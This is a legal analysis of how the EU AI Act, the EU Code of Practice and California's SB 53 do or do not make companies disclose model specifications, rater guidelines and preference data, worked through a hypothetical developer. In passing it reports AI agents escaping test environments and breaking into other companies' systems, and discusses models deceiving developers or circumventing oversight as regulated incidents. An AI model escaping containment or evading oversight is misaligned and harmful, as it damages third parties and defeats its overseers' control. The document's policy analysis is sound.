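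The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such breaches include failing to comply with a request for information and giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For Larkmoor, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $60 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

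Anything Larkmoor hands over stays confidential. Article 53(7) applies the secrecy rules of Article 78 to documentation obtained under Article 53. The Code's drafters explain that recipients must respect trade secrets and protect the information against cyberattacks. Even if the AI Office obtained the whole guide, the public would not see it. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may sometimes publicise measures against a company, so the public might learn something if the Office took measures against Larkmoor.

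### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers that week. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right if Euractiv had already reported them. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU gives the date as 24 August.

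The requests' legal force is less clear than the early reports suggested. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises AI systems rather than models, companies may ignore a simple request, and according to Mondaq they risk a fine only if they give a wrong or misleading answer. Euractiv reported that model developers must answer, but would risk a fine for silence only after a second request.

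The text of the Act is stricter. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with such a request, without requiring a reminder. This probably means that developers had a legal duty to answer from the start and that the Commission chose to give them a second chance.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright and missing Summaries. In October it was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request does not establish a breach.

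On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

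None of the reported questions is about specifications, rater guidelines or preference data, though an answer about changed safety practices might mention new training. The Commission has prioritized security, incidents and copyright, which is understandable when agents are breaking into other companies' systems. So nobody has yet tested how far Article 91 applies to a company's post-training files.

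The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to write. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. The Office would have the same difficulty checking a 66-word account of how raters worked. Someone who wrote or used Larkmoor's guide would know whether the account was true, and could report a false one through the confidential tool the Commission has opened for technology workers.

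### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus did not change the documentation duties. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to Articles 53, 91 or 92. But the Omnibus gave the Commission more power over companies that build AI systems on their own models, as Larkmoor does with its chatbot app. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists new powers in Articles 75a to 75c to carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose fines and periodic penalties.

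During an inspection, officials can visit the company's premises and interview anyone subject to the investigation. This could give them a better chance of seeing the rater guide than a written request would, but the inspection has to concern the chatbot's own compliance with the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative or deceptive techniques among the practices the Act prohibits. If the Commission suspected Larkmoor's chatbot of manipulating users, it would have good reason to look at what the company had told raters about persuasion and to question the employee who wrote those pages.

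### The exemption for open-source models

Some companies don't have to write the documentation. Suppose a small developer trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold for systemic risk. Article 53(2) exempts the developer from the duties to regulators and downstream providers if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use.

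None of these conditions concerns post-training. The developer can publish every parameter and keep its rater guide secret, without having to describe its raters or its aims to the AI Office. The Commission could send the developer a request under Article 91, but the rater guide would rarely be necessary to check the developer's two remaining duties, on the Summary and copyright.

Openness does let outsiders run the model on their own computers, without the company's system prompt, and test it for as long as they like. A researcher could confirm its neutrality on immigration far more thoroughly than a closed model's, but would have no better idea whether the developer had asked for that neutrality or the raters had simply preferred it.

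The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so Larkmoor would have to complete every field of the documentation even if it released its model's parameters under an open-source licence.

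## The EU Code of Practice and the model specification

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to tell the AI Office how they intend their model to behave. The promise covers only systemic-risk models. It appears in Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which lists the contents of a Model Report, the safety report a signatory gives the AI Office when it puts a model on the market. Neither the Summary nor the documentation form describes the model's intended behavior.

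Under point (4) of the measure, the report must contain a specification of how the company intends the model to operate, including:

- the principles the model is meant to follow
- how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory has to cover all four items. A signatory can provide the specification as a link, so a company that has already published its specification has almost nothing left to do. Larkmoor hasn't published its specification, so it has to give the AI Office the text.

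Suppose Larkmoor's 60 pages contain 41 principles. Nine concern weapons, cyberattacks, human control of the model and the manipulation of users. The other 32 cover matters such as tone, religion, erotic fiction and politics, and include the rule on contested political questions. Point (4) leaves some doubt about whether the AI Office should receive all 41 or only the nine.

### The case for nine

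In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argues that the clause's purpose is to give the AI Office the specification it needs to judge whether a company's safeguards suit the systemic risks its model poses.

His first reason is that companies use specifications to reduce risk, either by training a model on the principles or by noticing when it departs from them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users, which the company had not intended. His second reason is that the specification is part of the Model Report, which signatories write to inform the AI Office about systemic risk and what they are doing about it.

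Chan concludes that a specification must cover all intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk, in enough detail for the AI Office to assess it. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. Such facts could help an attacker, but also a student or someone working on defences, so the company should explain which facts it allows. On this reading, Larkmoor would describe its nine principles thoroughly and could leave out the rest.

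Chan applies the same limit to conflicts between principles. He writes that OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles and therefore more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs. The number of pairs among n principles is

n × (n − 1) / 2

Thirty principles make only 435 pairs, and it takes 41 to get past 800. Chan may have meant about 41 principles, or counted each pair of 30 in both orders, which gives 870. Either way, explaining every pair would be a huge amount of work, so he would require explanations only for significant conflicts, such as the one between honesty and withholding dangerous information.

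Even if the task were limited to systemic risk, Larkmoor would still have to look through 324 of its 820 pairs to find the significant ones. Those 324 pairs each include at least one of the nine risk-related principles, and a principle about weapons can conflict with one about honesty or politeness.

However, the Code requires less of companies than Chan's figure suggests. Signatories have to state how the model prioritises "different kinds of principles and instructions", so they can rank groups of rules instead of comparing each pair. Larkmoor could put its safety rules first, then its customers' instructions, then its users' instructions, and then its default rules on style and opinion. That ranking would settle most of the conflicts. OpenAI has such a ranking, which it calls a chain of command, and Chan accepts it as one way to meet the requirement. The number of pairs is therefore a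 weak reason for leaving out the principles on politics.

Chan asks for more system prompts than the Code clearly requires. The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but a company may run one model with several prompts. Chan would have signatories provide the prompts for all of their own products that use the model. His example is xAI's Grok 4. Its chat prompt told the model to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some loaded political questions, and its prompt for developers did not. An official who had only one of the two would misjudge how the model behaves in the other product.

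He also relies on recital (b), one of the chapter's introductory principles, under which companies consider the software a model may be built into. If that argument failed, the AI Office could probably request the prompts under Measure 10.1, which entitles it to a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems.

Larkmoor would therefore send the prompts for its website and its phone app. It would not have to send the prompt written for the publisher's civics app by the publisher, because Larkmoor could not have known it when it released the model. Chan adds that the prompts a company submits have to match the ones it uses. He suggests that officials compare the submitted prompts with those that outsiders have extracted from the products, though extracted copies can be unreliable.

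### The case for all 41

Point (4) covers "the principles that the model is intended to follow" and does not mention risk. Some other provisions in the chapter are explicitly limited to systemic risk. For example, signatories report the results of evaluations "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and they publish summaries only as far as systemic risk makes it necessary. Point (4) could easily have included similar words.

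Chan makes a similar argument in a footnote. The drafters wrote "if available" in other clauses but not in this one, so he infers that a signatory can't claim to have no intentions for its model. If that omission is significant, the lack of any reference to systemic risk should be too. The drafters also note that people often call such a document a "model specification". The best-known document with that name, OpenAI's, covers political neutrality as well as weapons.

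Recital (i) strongly supports Chan's reading, though. In it, signatories accept that every measure "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". According to the recital, this is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Larkmoor could reasonably say that its rule on erotic fiction has nothing to do with that objective.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines another part of the Code, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, and also considers general principles of EU law such as proportionality. The same method can be used to weigh these arguments about point (4). The ordinary meaning favours all 41 principles, the purpose favours nine,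 and the surrounding text gives some support to each.

Under recital (c), the "level of detail in documentation and reporting" should be proportionate to the systemic risks. This affects how much a company writes about a principle more than whether it mentions it. Larkmoor could therefore compromise by stating each of the 41 principles in a line and explaining the nine in full.

This would also solve a practical problem with Chan's reading, which leaves the company to decide which principles matter to systemic risk. The AI Office can't easily check that decision without seeing what the company left out. Chan recognises that companies may omit something important, and notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models had no principles on how independently a model should act. He suggests that officials look for clues in a company's advertisements, evaluations and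 descriptions of training data, and ask whether an omission was deliberate. A complete list would save them most of that work.

The compromise is the better reading, but it is too uncertain to bind a company that disagrees. Unless the AI Office issues contrary guidance, Larkmoor could defend a report that covers only the nine.

| Part of the specification | Literal reading | Chan's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
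| Principles | All 41 | The nine that bear on systemic risk, in detail |
| Priorities | A ranking of all kinds of principles and instructions | How the model handles significant conflicts |
| Refusal topics | Every topic on which the model should refuse | Topics that bear on systemic risk, such as weapons |
| System prompt | At least one, but unclear which | Those of all Larkmoor's own products |

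### Whether political neutrality bears on systemic risk

On Chan's reading, Larkmoor has to report its rule on contested political questions only if the rule could significantly affect a systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

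Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples in the European Commission's text that include risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The text lists discriminatory bias and "misalignment with human values" among the model tendencies that could be a source of risk. A politically slanted chatbot with millions of users seems to fit this description quite well.

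One-sided answers about immigration might still not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can be just as one-sided. Larkmoor could consider the risk to democratic processes, conclude that slanted answers don't depend on advanced capabilities, and stop there.

It can't dismiss harmful manipulation in this way, because that risk is always on the list. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A rule against writing a different false message for each group of voters clearly addresses this risk. Larkmoor's neutrality rule is a harder case, because a chatbot that tells a user immigration should fall may influence the user without pursuing a strategy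 or targeting anyone.

Chan nevertheless thinks that the non-partisan line in Grok's prompt could reduce the risk of manipulation, and Larkmoor's rule has a similar effect. If Larkmoor adopted the rule partly to stop its chatbot from swaying elections, the rule is a safeguard and would belong both in the specification and under Measure 7.3, where signatories describe all their safety mitigations. If Larkmoor adopted it only to avoid annoying customers, the company has a better argument for leaving it out, although the rule has the same effect on users. The reason for the rule may be recorded only in the company's own emails.

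The other version of Larkmoor, which trains its chatbot to take positions and defend them, has a weaker case for silence, because a chatbot that argues for its views in millions of conversations comes closer to large-scale persuasion. Still, the company would first have to conclude that its own product poses a risk of manipulation.

Companies have not yet settled how to assess this risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes election interference and influence operations under harmful manipulation but describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI believes that measures such as monitoring after release may work better against this risk than tests before release. A company that shared this view might well leave its model's neutrality off its list of safeguards. That omission would make little practical difference in OpenAI's case, because anyone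 can read its model specification.

Many other choices have no plausible connection to any of the four risks. These include how the chatbot talks about religion, whether it writes erotic fiction for adults, and how bluntly it criticises a user's business plan. If the AI Office accepts Chan's reading, it will receive the passages on these choices only from companies that send their whole specification anyway.

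### Rater guidelines and preference data in the Model Report

Larkmoor's report must also contain a high-level description of how it developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how this differs from the way it developed its other models on the market. Larkmoor could reuse the 66-word account of its comparisons that it wrote for the documentation form. Signatories may also refer the AI Office to information they have already provided instead of repeating it.

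None of the chapter's ten commitments mentions rater guidelines or preference data. The glossary mentions "human annotators", but only as people who take part in evaluating models.

Some of this material could reach the AI Office as a description of safeguards. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data and "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests". If Larkmoor used 30,000 of its comparisons to train the chatbot to refuse help with weapons, and the raters followed ten pages of the guide, Larkmoor must describe this training in the Model Report and explain its limitations. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep a detailed description ready for the AI Office for at least ten years after the model's release.

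Larkmoor would find it hard to describe this training in detail without explaining which answers the raters were supposed to prefer. It would not have to attach the ten pages, but an official could learn roughly what was in them from the description. The description would cover the four pages on contested political topics only if Larkmoor counted neutrality as a safeguard.

The report can also cover AI feedback, because signatories describe how they use the model in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If Larkmoor uses its current chatbot to judge answers for the next one, it has to report that use, but not the prompt it uses to tell the chatbot what to prefer.

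Point (4) provides the strongest argument for disclosing the rater guide itself. The clause applies to a company's intentions, whatever the company calls the document that contains them. If a developer had a 120-page rater guide and no specification, its intentions would be in the guide, and the developer would have to hand over the guide or write a specification based on it.

Larkmoor has a specification, but its rule on politics depends on the word "contested", which only the guide explains. Chan cites a dictionary that defines "specify" as stating something explicitly and in detail. If the rule belongs in the report, the AI Office could fairly argue that Larkmoor hasn't specified the rule until it says which topics are contested.

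The list of refusal topics might lead to the same result. Suppose a user tells the chatbot to say which side it takes on immigration, and it declines. It has arguably refused an instruction on that topic, so Larkmoor would have to list immigration and every other contested topic. An official reading the list could notice that the human cause of climate change was missing. Larkmoor would reply that the chatbot discusses all the contested topics at length and withholds only its verdict. That answer is probably good enough, since the clause is about topics and the chatbot doesn't refuse to discuss any of these.

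### Who sees the specification, and when

Larkmoor must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The secrecy rules that protect its training documentation also protect the report.

The AI Office may receive the specification after the model is released. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it submits an interim report on why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not need to include the specification, so people could be using Larkmoor's chatbot for three weeks before any official sees its principles.

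Companies must also keep the Model Report up to date. Suppose Larkmoor reverses its rule on political questions in June and retrains the chatbot. Its public Summary might not change. If the reversal materially undermines Larkmoor's case that the risks are acceptable, it must update the Model Report before releasing the new version, but Larkmoor would probably say the reversal doesn't undermine that case.

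For its most capable models, however, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what its setting allows) have not changed. A chatbot that has started to offer opinions has a new propensity, so this exception would not apply. If the rule belongs in the specification at all, the AI Office should receive the new wording within about six months, with a changelog of how and why the report changed. Larkmoor could still avoid this update if it was going to release a more capable model within a month, or if the new version met the Code's test for being at least as safe as an earlier one.

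OpenAI describes its own practice more narrowly. In its framework, the company considers an update unnecessary if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed", and it does not mention propensities. Under that wording, retraining a model to have different values would not by itself lead to a new report. The framework is a public summary of a longer document, so OpenAI's internal rule may be closer to the Code.

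The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't require it to include the specification. Signatories need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

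A researcher could argue that publishing some principles is necessary. People who know that a model should refuse to write targeted propaganda can report it when it fails to refuse, which helps assess the risk of manipulation. This is a decent argument for publishing Larkmoor's nine principles on systemic risk, but it would be difficult to extend to the rule on contested questions and impossible to extend to the rules on tone.

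Outside evaluators may be able to learn more by testing. Signatories must normally give a suitable number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question. Signatories usually may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator studying manipulation could put the same political questions to both versions and compare the answers, but would learn nothing about neutrality from the comparison if Larkmoor had trained both versions to be neutral.

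### Companies that signed, and companies that didn't

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has promised to give the AI Office a specification and its system prompts, but not a completed documentation form.

Most of the companies on the list may never have to write a Model Report. The experts who chaired the safety chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^27, Larkmoor's model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and Larkmoor might not have to give the AI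 Office a specification.

Meta refused to sign the Code because it considers it a restriction on innovation (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not listed as signatories either. According to the European Commission, Meta did sign a separate code on the transparency of AI-generated content, but that code supports different duties, which concern marking AI output.

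According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that don't sign the Code lose the legal certainty signatories have. In guidelines that Chan quotes, the Commission expects these companies to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives non-signatories choose.

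If Larkmoor had not signed, its gap analysis would have to address Measure 7.1. Larkmoor could still provide its specification, or it could offer other evidence that lets the AI Office judge its safeguards, such as test results showing that the chatbot refuses to help with weapons. It would have little reason to mention its rule on political questions, because the argument for disclosing all 41 principles depends on the wording of a commitment that only signatories have made. A non-signatory's duties under this part of the Act concern systemic risk, so the Commission could probably expect no more than Chan's narrower reading requires.

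### How the clause could change

The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If that period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The review could add rater guidelines to the Model Report or settle which principles a specification must contain. But the Commission will invite, but not require, signatories to sign an updated text, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time, so a stricter clause would apply only to companies that accepted it.

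Guidance would be quicker, because the AI Office can explain how it understands the existing text, and signatories have already agreed in recital (i) to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. The Office could use guidance to ask for a one-line statement of every principle without asking anyone to sign again. Requiring rater guides this way would be harder, because the chapter's commitments don't mention them.

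## California's SB 53 and the safety frameworks it makes public

Under the EU Code, Larkmoor's specification goes to the AI Office and the public never sees it. Under California's SB 53, companies have to post most of the required information on their own websites, but nearly all of it concerns catastrophic risk. A reader could learn how Larkmoor tries to stop its chatbot from helping with biological weapons, but not why the chatbot won't take a side on immigration.

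SB 53 was California's second attempt at a law on the most advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047. Legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly then passed it by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

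### What companies must publish

SB 53's main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. None of the ten mentions specifications, rater guidelines or preference data, but a company could discuss some of this material under several of them.

| Subject of the framework | Where training material might come in |
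| --- | --- |
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | Only if a standard deals with it |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Nowhere obvious |
| Mitigations for those risks | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Review of assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Whether the refusal training is good enough |
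| Use of outside assessors | Their tests of the refusal training |
| Updates to the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | Whether retraining counts as a substantial change |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Nowhere obvious |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Retraining after an incident |
| Internal governance | Who approves changes to safety training |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | Principles on human control |

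A company can cover each subject briefly because, according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Larkmoor has to explain how it approaches mitigations, but it decides how much to write.

The second public document is a transparency report, which all frontier developers, large and small, must publish by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output (such as text or images), the intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to meet the requirements of their framework for that model. Companies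 can include all of this in a model's system card or model card.

Larkmoor could complete most of the seven items in a few minutes. None of them concerns how it trained the model. California deals with training data in a separate law, AB 2013.

### Which risks count

Most values fall outside SB 53 because of how the Act defines a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, gives the definition as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

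- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes some risks even at that scale, such as those from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

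SB 53's list of risks is shorter than the EU Code's, which also includes harmful manipulation. If two of the nine principles that Larkmoor would report to the AI Office on Chan's reading concern the manipulation of users, those two would normally fall outside California's list, leaving seven. Manipulation could still count if a model acting on its own defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident, but the list doesn't cover a chatbot that slowly shifts its users' opinions.

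Larkmoor's rule on contested political questions is therefore clearly outside the definition. Even if a slanted chatbot changed the result of an election, it would not have killed anyone or destroyed property, and its influence would be spread over millions of conversations.

The committee's analysis warned legislators that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans and that large parts of the population could become highly susceptible to the "preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". It lists this among the risks of frontier models, but the bill imposes no duty that addresses it. The omission is defensible, because people can agree on what counts as a mass-casualty event much more easily than on what counts as a slanted answer. But it leaves the public with no right under SB 53 to learn how a company chose the slant.

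### How training material could still come in

A specification is most likely to appear in a framework's description of mitigations. Larkmoor's training against weapons requests is a mitigation, and a framework that relied on it could hardly omit it. But one sentence would be enough: "We train our models to refuse requests for help with weapons, following our behavioural specification." Readers would learn that Larkmoor has a specification, but not where it draws the line between general facts about a virus and help with a weapon, which is probably what the rater guide's ten pages on weapons are about.

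The framework must also explain how Larkmoor manages risks from using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that accepts correction is less likely to circumvent oversight, so Larkmoor might describe the principles on human control that it trains into the chatbot. It could instead rely on monitoring software and access limits, and leave the model's values out. The Act requires Larkmoor to describe whichever approach it takes.

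The final summary in the transparency report could add a little more detail, because it covers the other steps Larkmoor took to fulfil its framework for a particular model. If the framework promises refusal training, the report on the March 2026 model should therefore include something about it. A company whose framework doesn't mention training has no training commitments to summarise.

Two of the seven basic items, intended uses and restrictions on use, have no link to catastrophic risk, and they could reveal something about Larkmoor's other 32 principles. For example, if the company's terms of service ban erotic fiction, Larkmoor must publish that ban because it is a generally applicable restriction. The chatbot's refusal to write erotic fiction probably follows from the same policy, so the public would learn the substance of a principle without seeing the specification.

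The rule on political questions is harder to fit in. Larkmoor's users can ask about immigration, so the rule governs how the chatbot answers and doesn't restrict any use. "Intended uses" would also reveal little if Larkmoor wrote "writing, research and general questions". The other version of Larkmoor, whose raters preferred answers that take a position, might sell its chatbot as a debating partner and list debate as an intended use. This would give the public a clue to the model's character, but only because the company was using that character to sell the chatbot.

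Larkmoor could reverse its political rule in June without publishing anything new under SB 53. A modified model needs a new transparency report only if the modification is substantial, and Larkmoor explains in its framework how it decides that. If its test is whether the model has become more capable of causing a catastrophe, retraining it to offer opinions wouldn't count as substantial. Even if Larkmoor published a new report, the release date might be the only one of the seven items to change.

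### Whether a specification in a framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. So if Larkmoor cites its specification in its framework, at least part of the specification might become legally binding.

Larkmoor's liability would depend on what it wrote in its framework. In the sentence about refusal training above, the company promises to train its models in a certain way. If it dropped that training from its next model without changing the framework, it would break the promise, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. If the chatbot was trained as described but still helped one user with a dangerous request, Larkmoor would have a good defence, because it never promised that the training would always work.

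If Larkmoor instead attached all 60 pages to the framework and promised to train its models to follow them, the rule on political questions would also be binding on a literal reading. Larkmoor could reply that a framework is defined as a set of protocols on catastrophic risk, so the other pages are not legally part of it even when attached. This is a strong argument, and a court would probably enforce only the seven principles that concern catastrophic risk. The whole specification would still become public, but only because Larkmoor chose to attach it.

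Larkmoor can also change the promises in its framework without anyone's approval. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act sets no standard for a good justification. This publication requirement may be more useful to the public than the penalty. If the cited specification is part of the framework, Larkmoor would have to publish its reason for any material change to the specification's rules on weapons, which the EU's Summary never requires.

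The penalties give companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that writes "we apply appropriate training measures" in its framework has made a promise that is difficult to break, while one that quotes ten pages of rater instructions has made dozens that a busy team might fail to keep. Larkmoor's lawyers would almost certainly advise the vague wording.

The Act also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Larkmoor could therefore violate the Act by falsely claiming that it trains against weapons requests. But SB 53 would not cover a claim that its chatbot was politically neutral, even if its rater guide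 favoured one party.

The penalties are small for a company of Larkmoor's size. One violation could cost it at most 0.05% of its $2 billion revenue, while the EU maximum is 3%. Only large frontier developers face penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish the seven-item report and avoid false statements, but they aren't mentioned in the Act's penalty clause.

### Redactions, confidential reports and whistleblowers

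California lets companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. If Larkmoor had quoted its rater guide in the framework, it could redact the passage and write "instructions to raters on biological weapons, withheld for public safety". That note would tell readers that such instructions exist, but a company can avoid writing one by leaving the instructions out of the framework.

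Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Larkmoor sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. They might describe how Larkmoor trains its models to accept oversight, but the Act doesn't require them to.

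Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Training could well have caused such behaviour, and an official might want to see the rater guide. But the reporting form has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, so Larkmoor could complete it without discussing the cause.

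Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report can be about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act's transparency rules. Someone on Larkmoor's safety team who knew that the promised refusal training had never happened could report it. If the company then punished that person, it would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report.

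The employee who wrote the four pages on contested topics probably doesn't have that kind of job, and nothing in those pages violates SB 53. Larkmoor's contracted raters, who read the guide every day, don't have this protection either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but keeping political instructions secret doesn't violate SB 53.

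### Complaints and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

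OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, and that it had found no sign of this in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

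The dispute came close to the question of a model's values, because deception and sabotage are the kind of behaviour a specification is meant to prevent. It also exposed a weakness in making companies follow their own rules, because OpenAI wrote the sentence and no regulator had to approve the wording before the company relied on its own interpretation. The good-faith exemption might not have helped OpenAI, because it applies to the ban on false statements and not to the duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI's defence would therefore depend on whether its reading of the framework was right.

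California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently not under SB 53. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the companies that OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into. Around the start of October, Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims in the lawsuit, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the same two, and neither outlet mentions a claim under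 SB 53. But the state could in principle treat a violation of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

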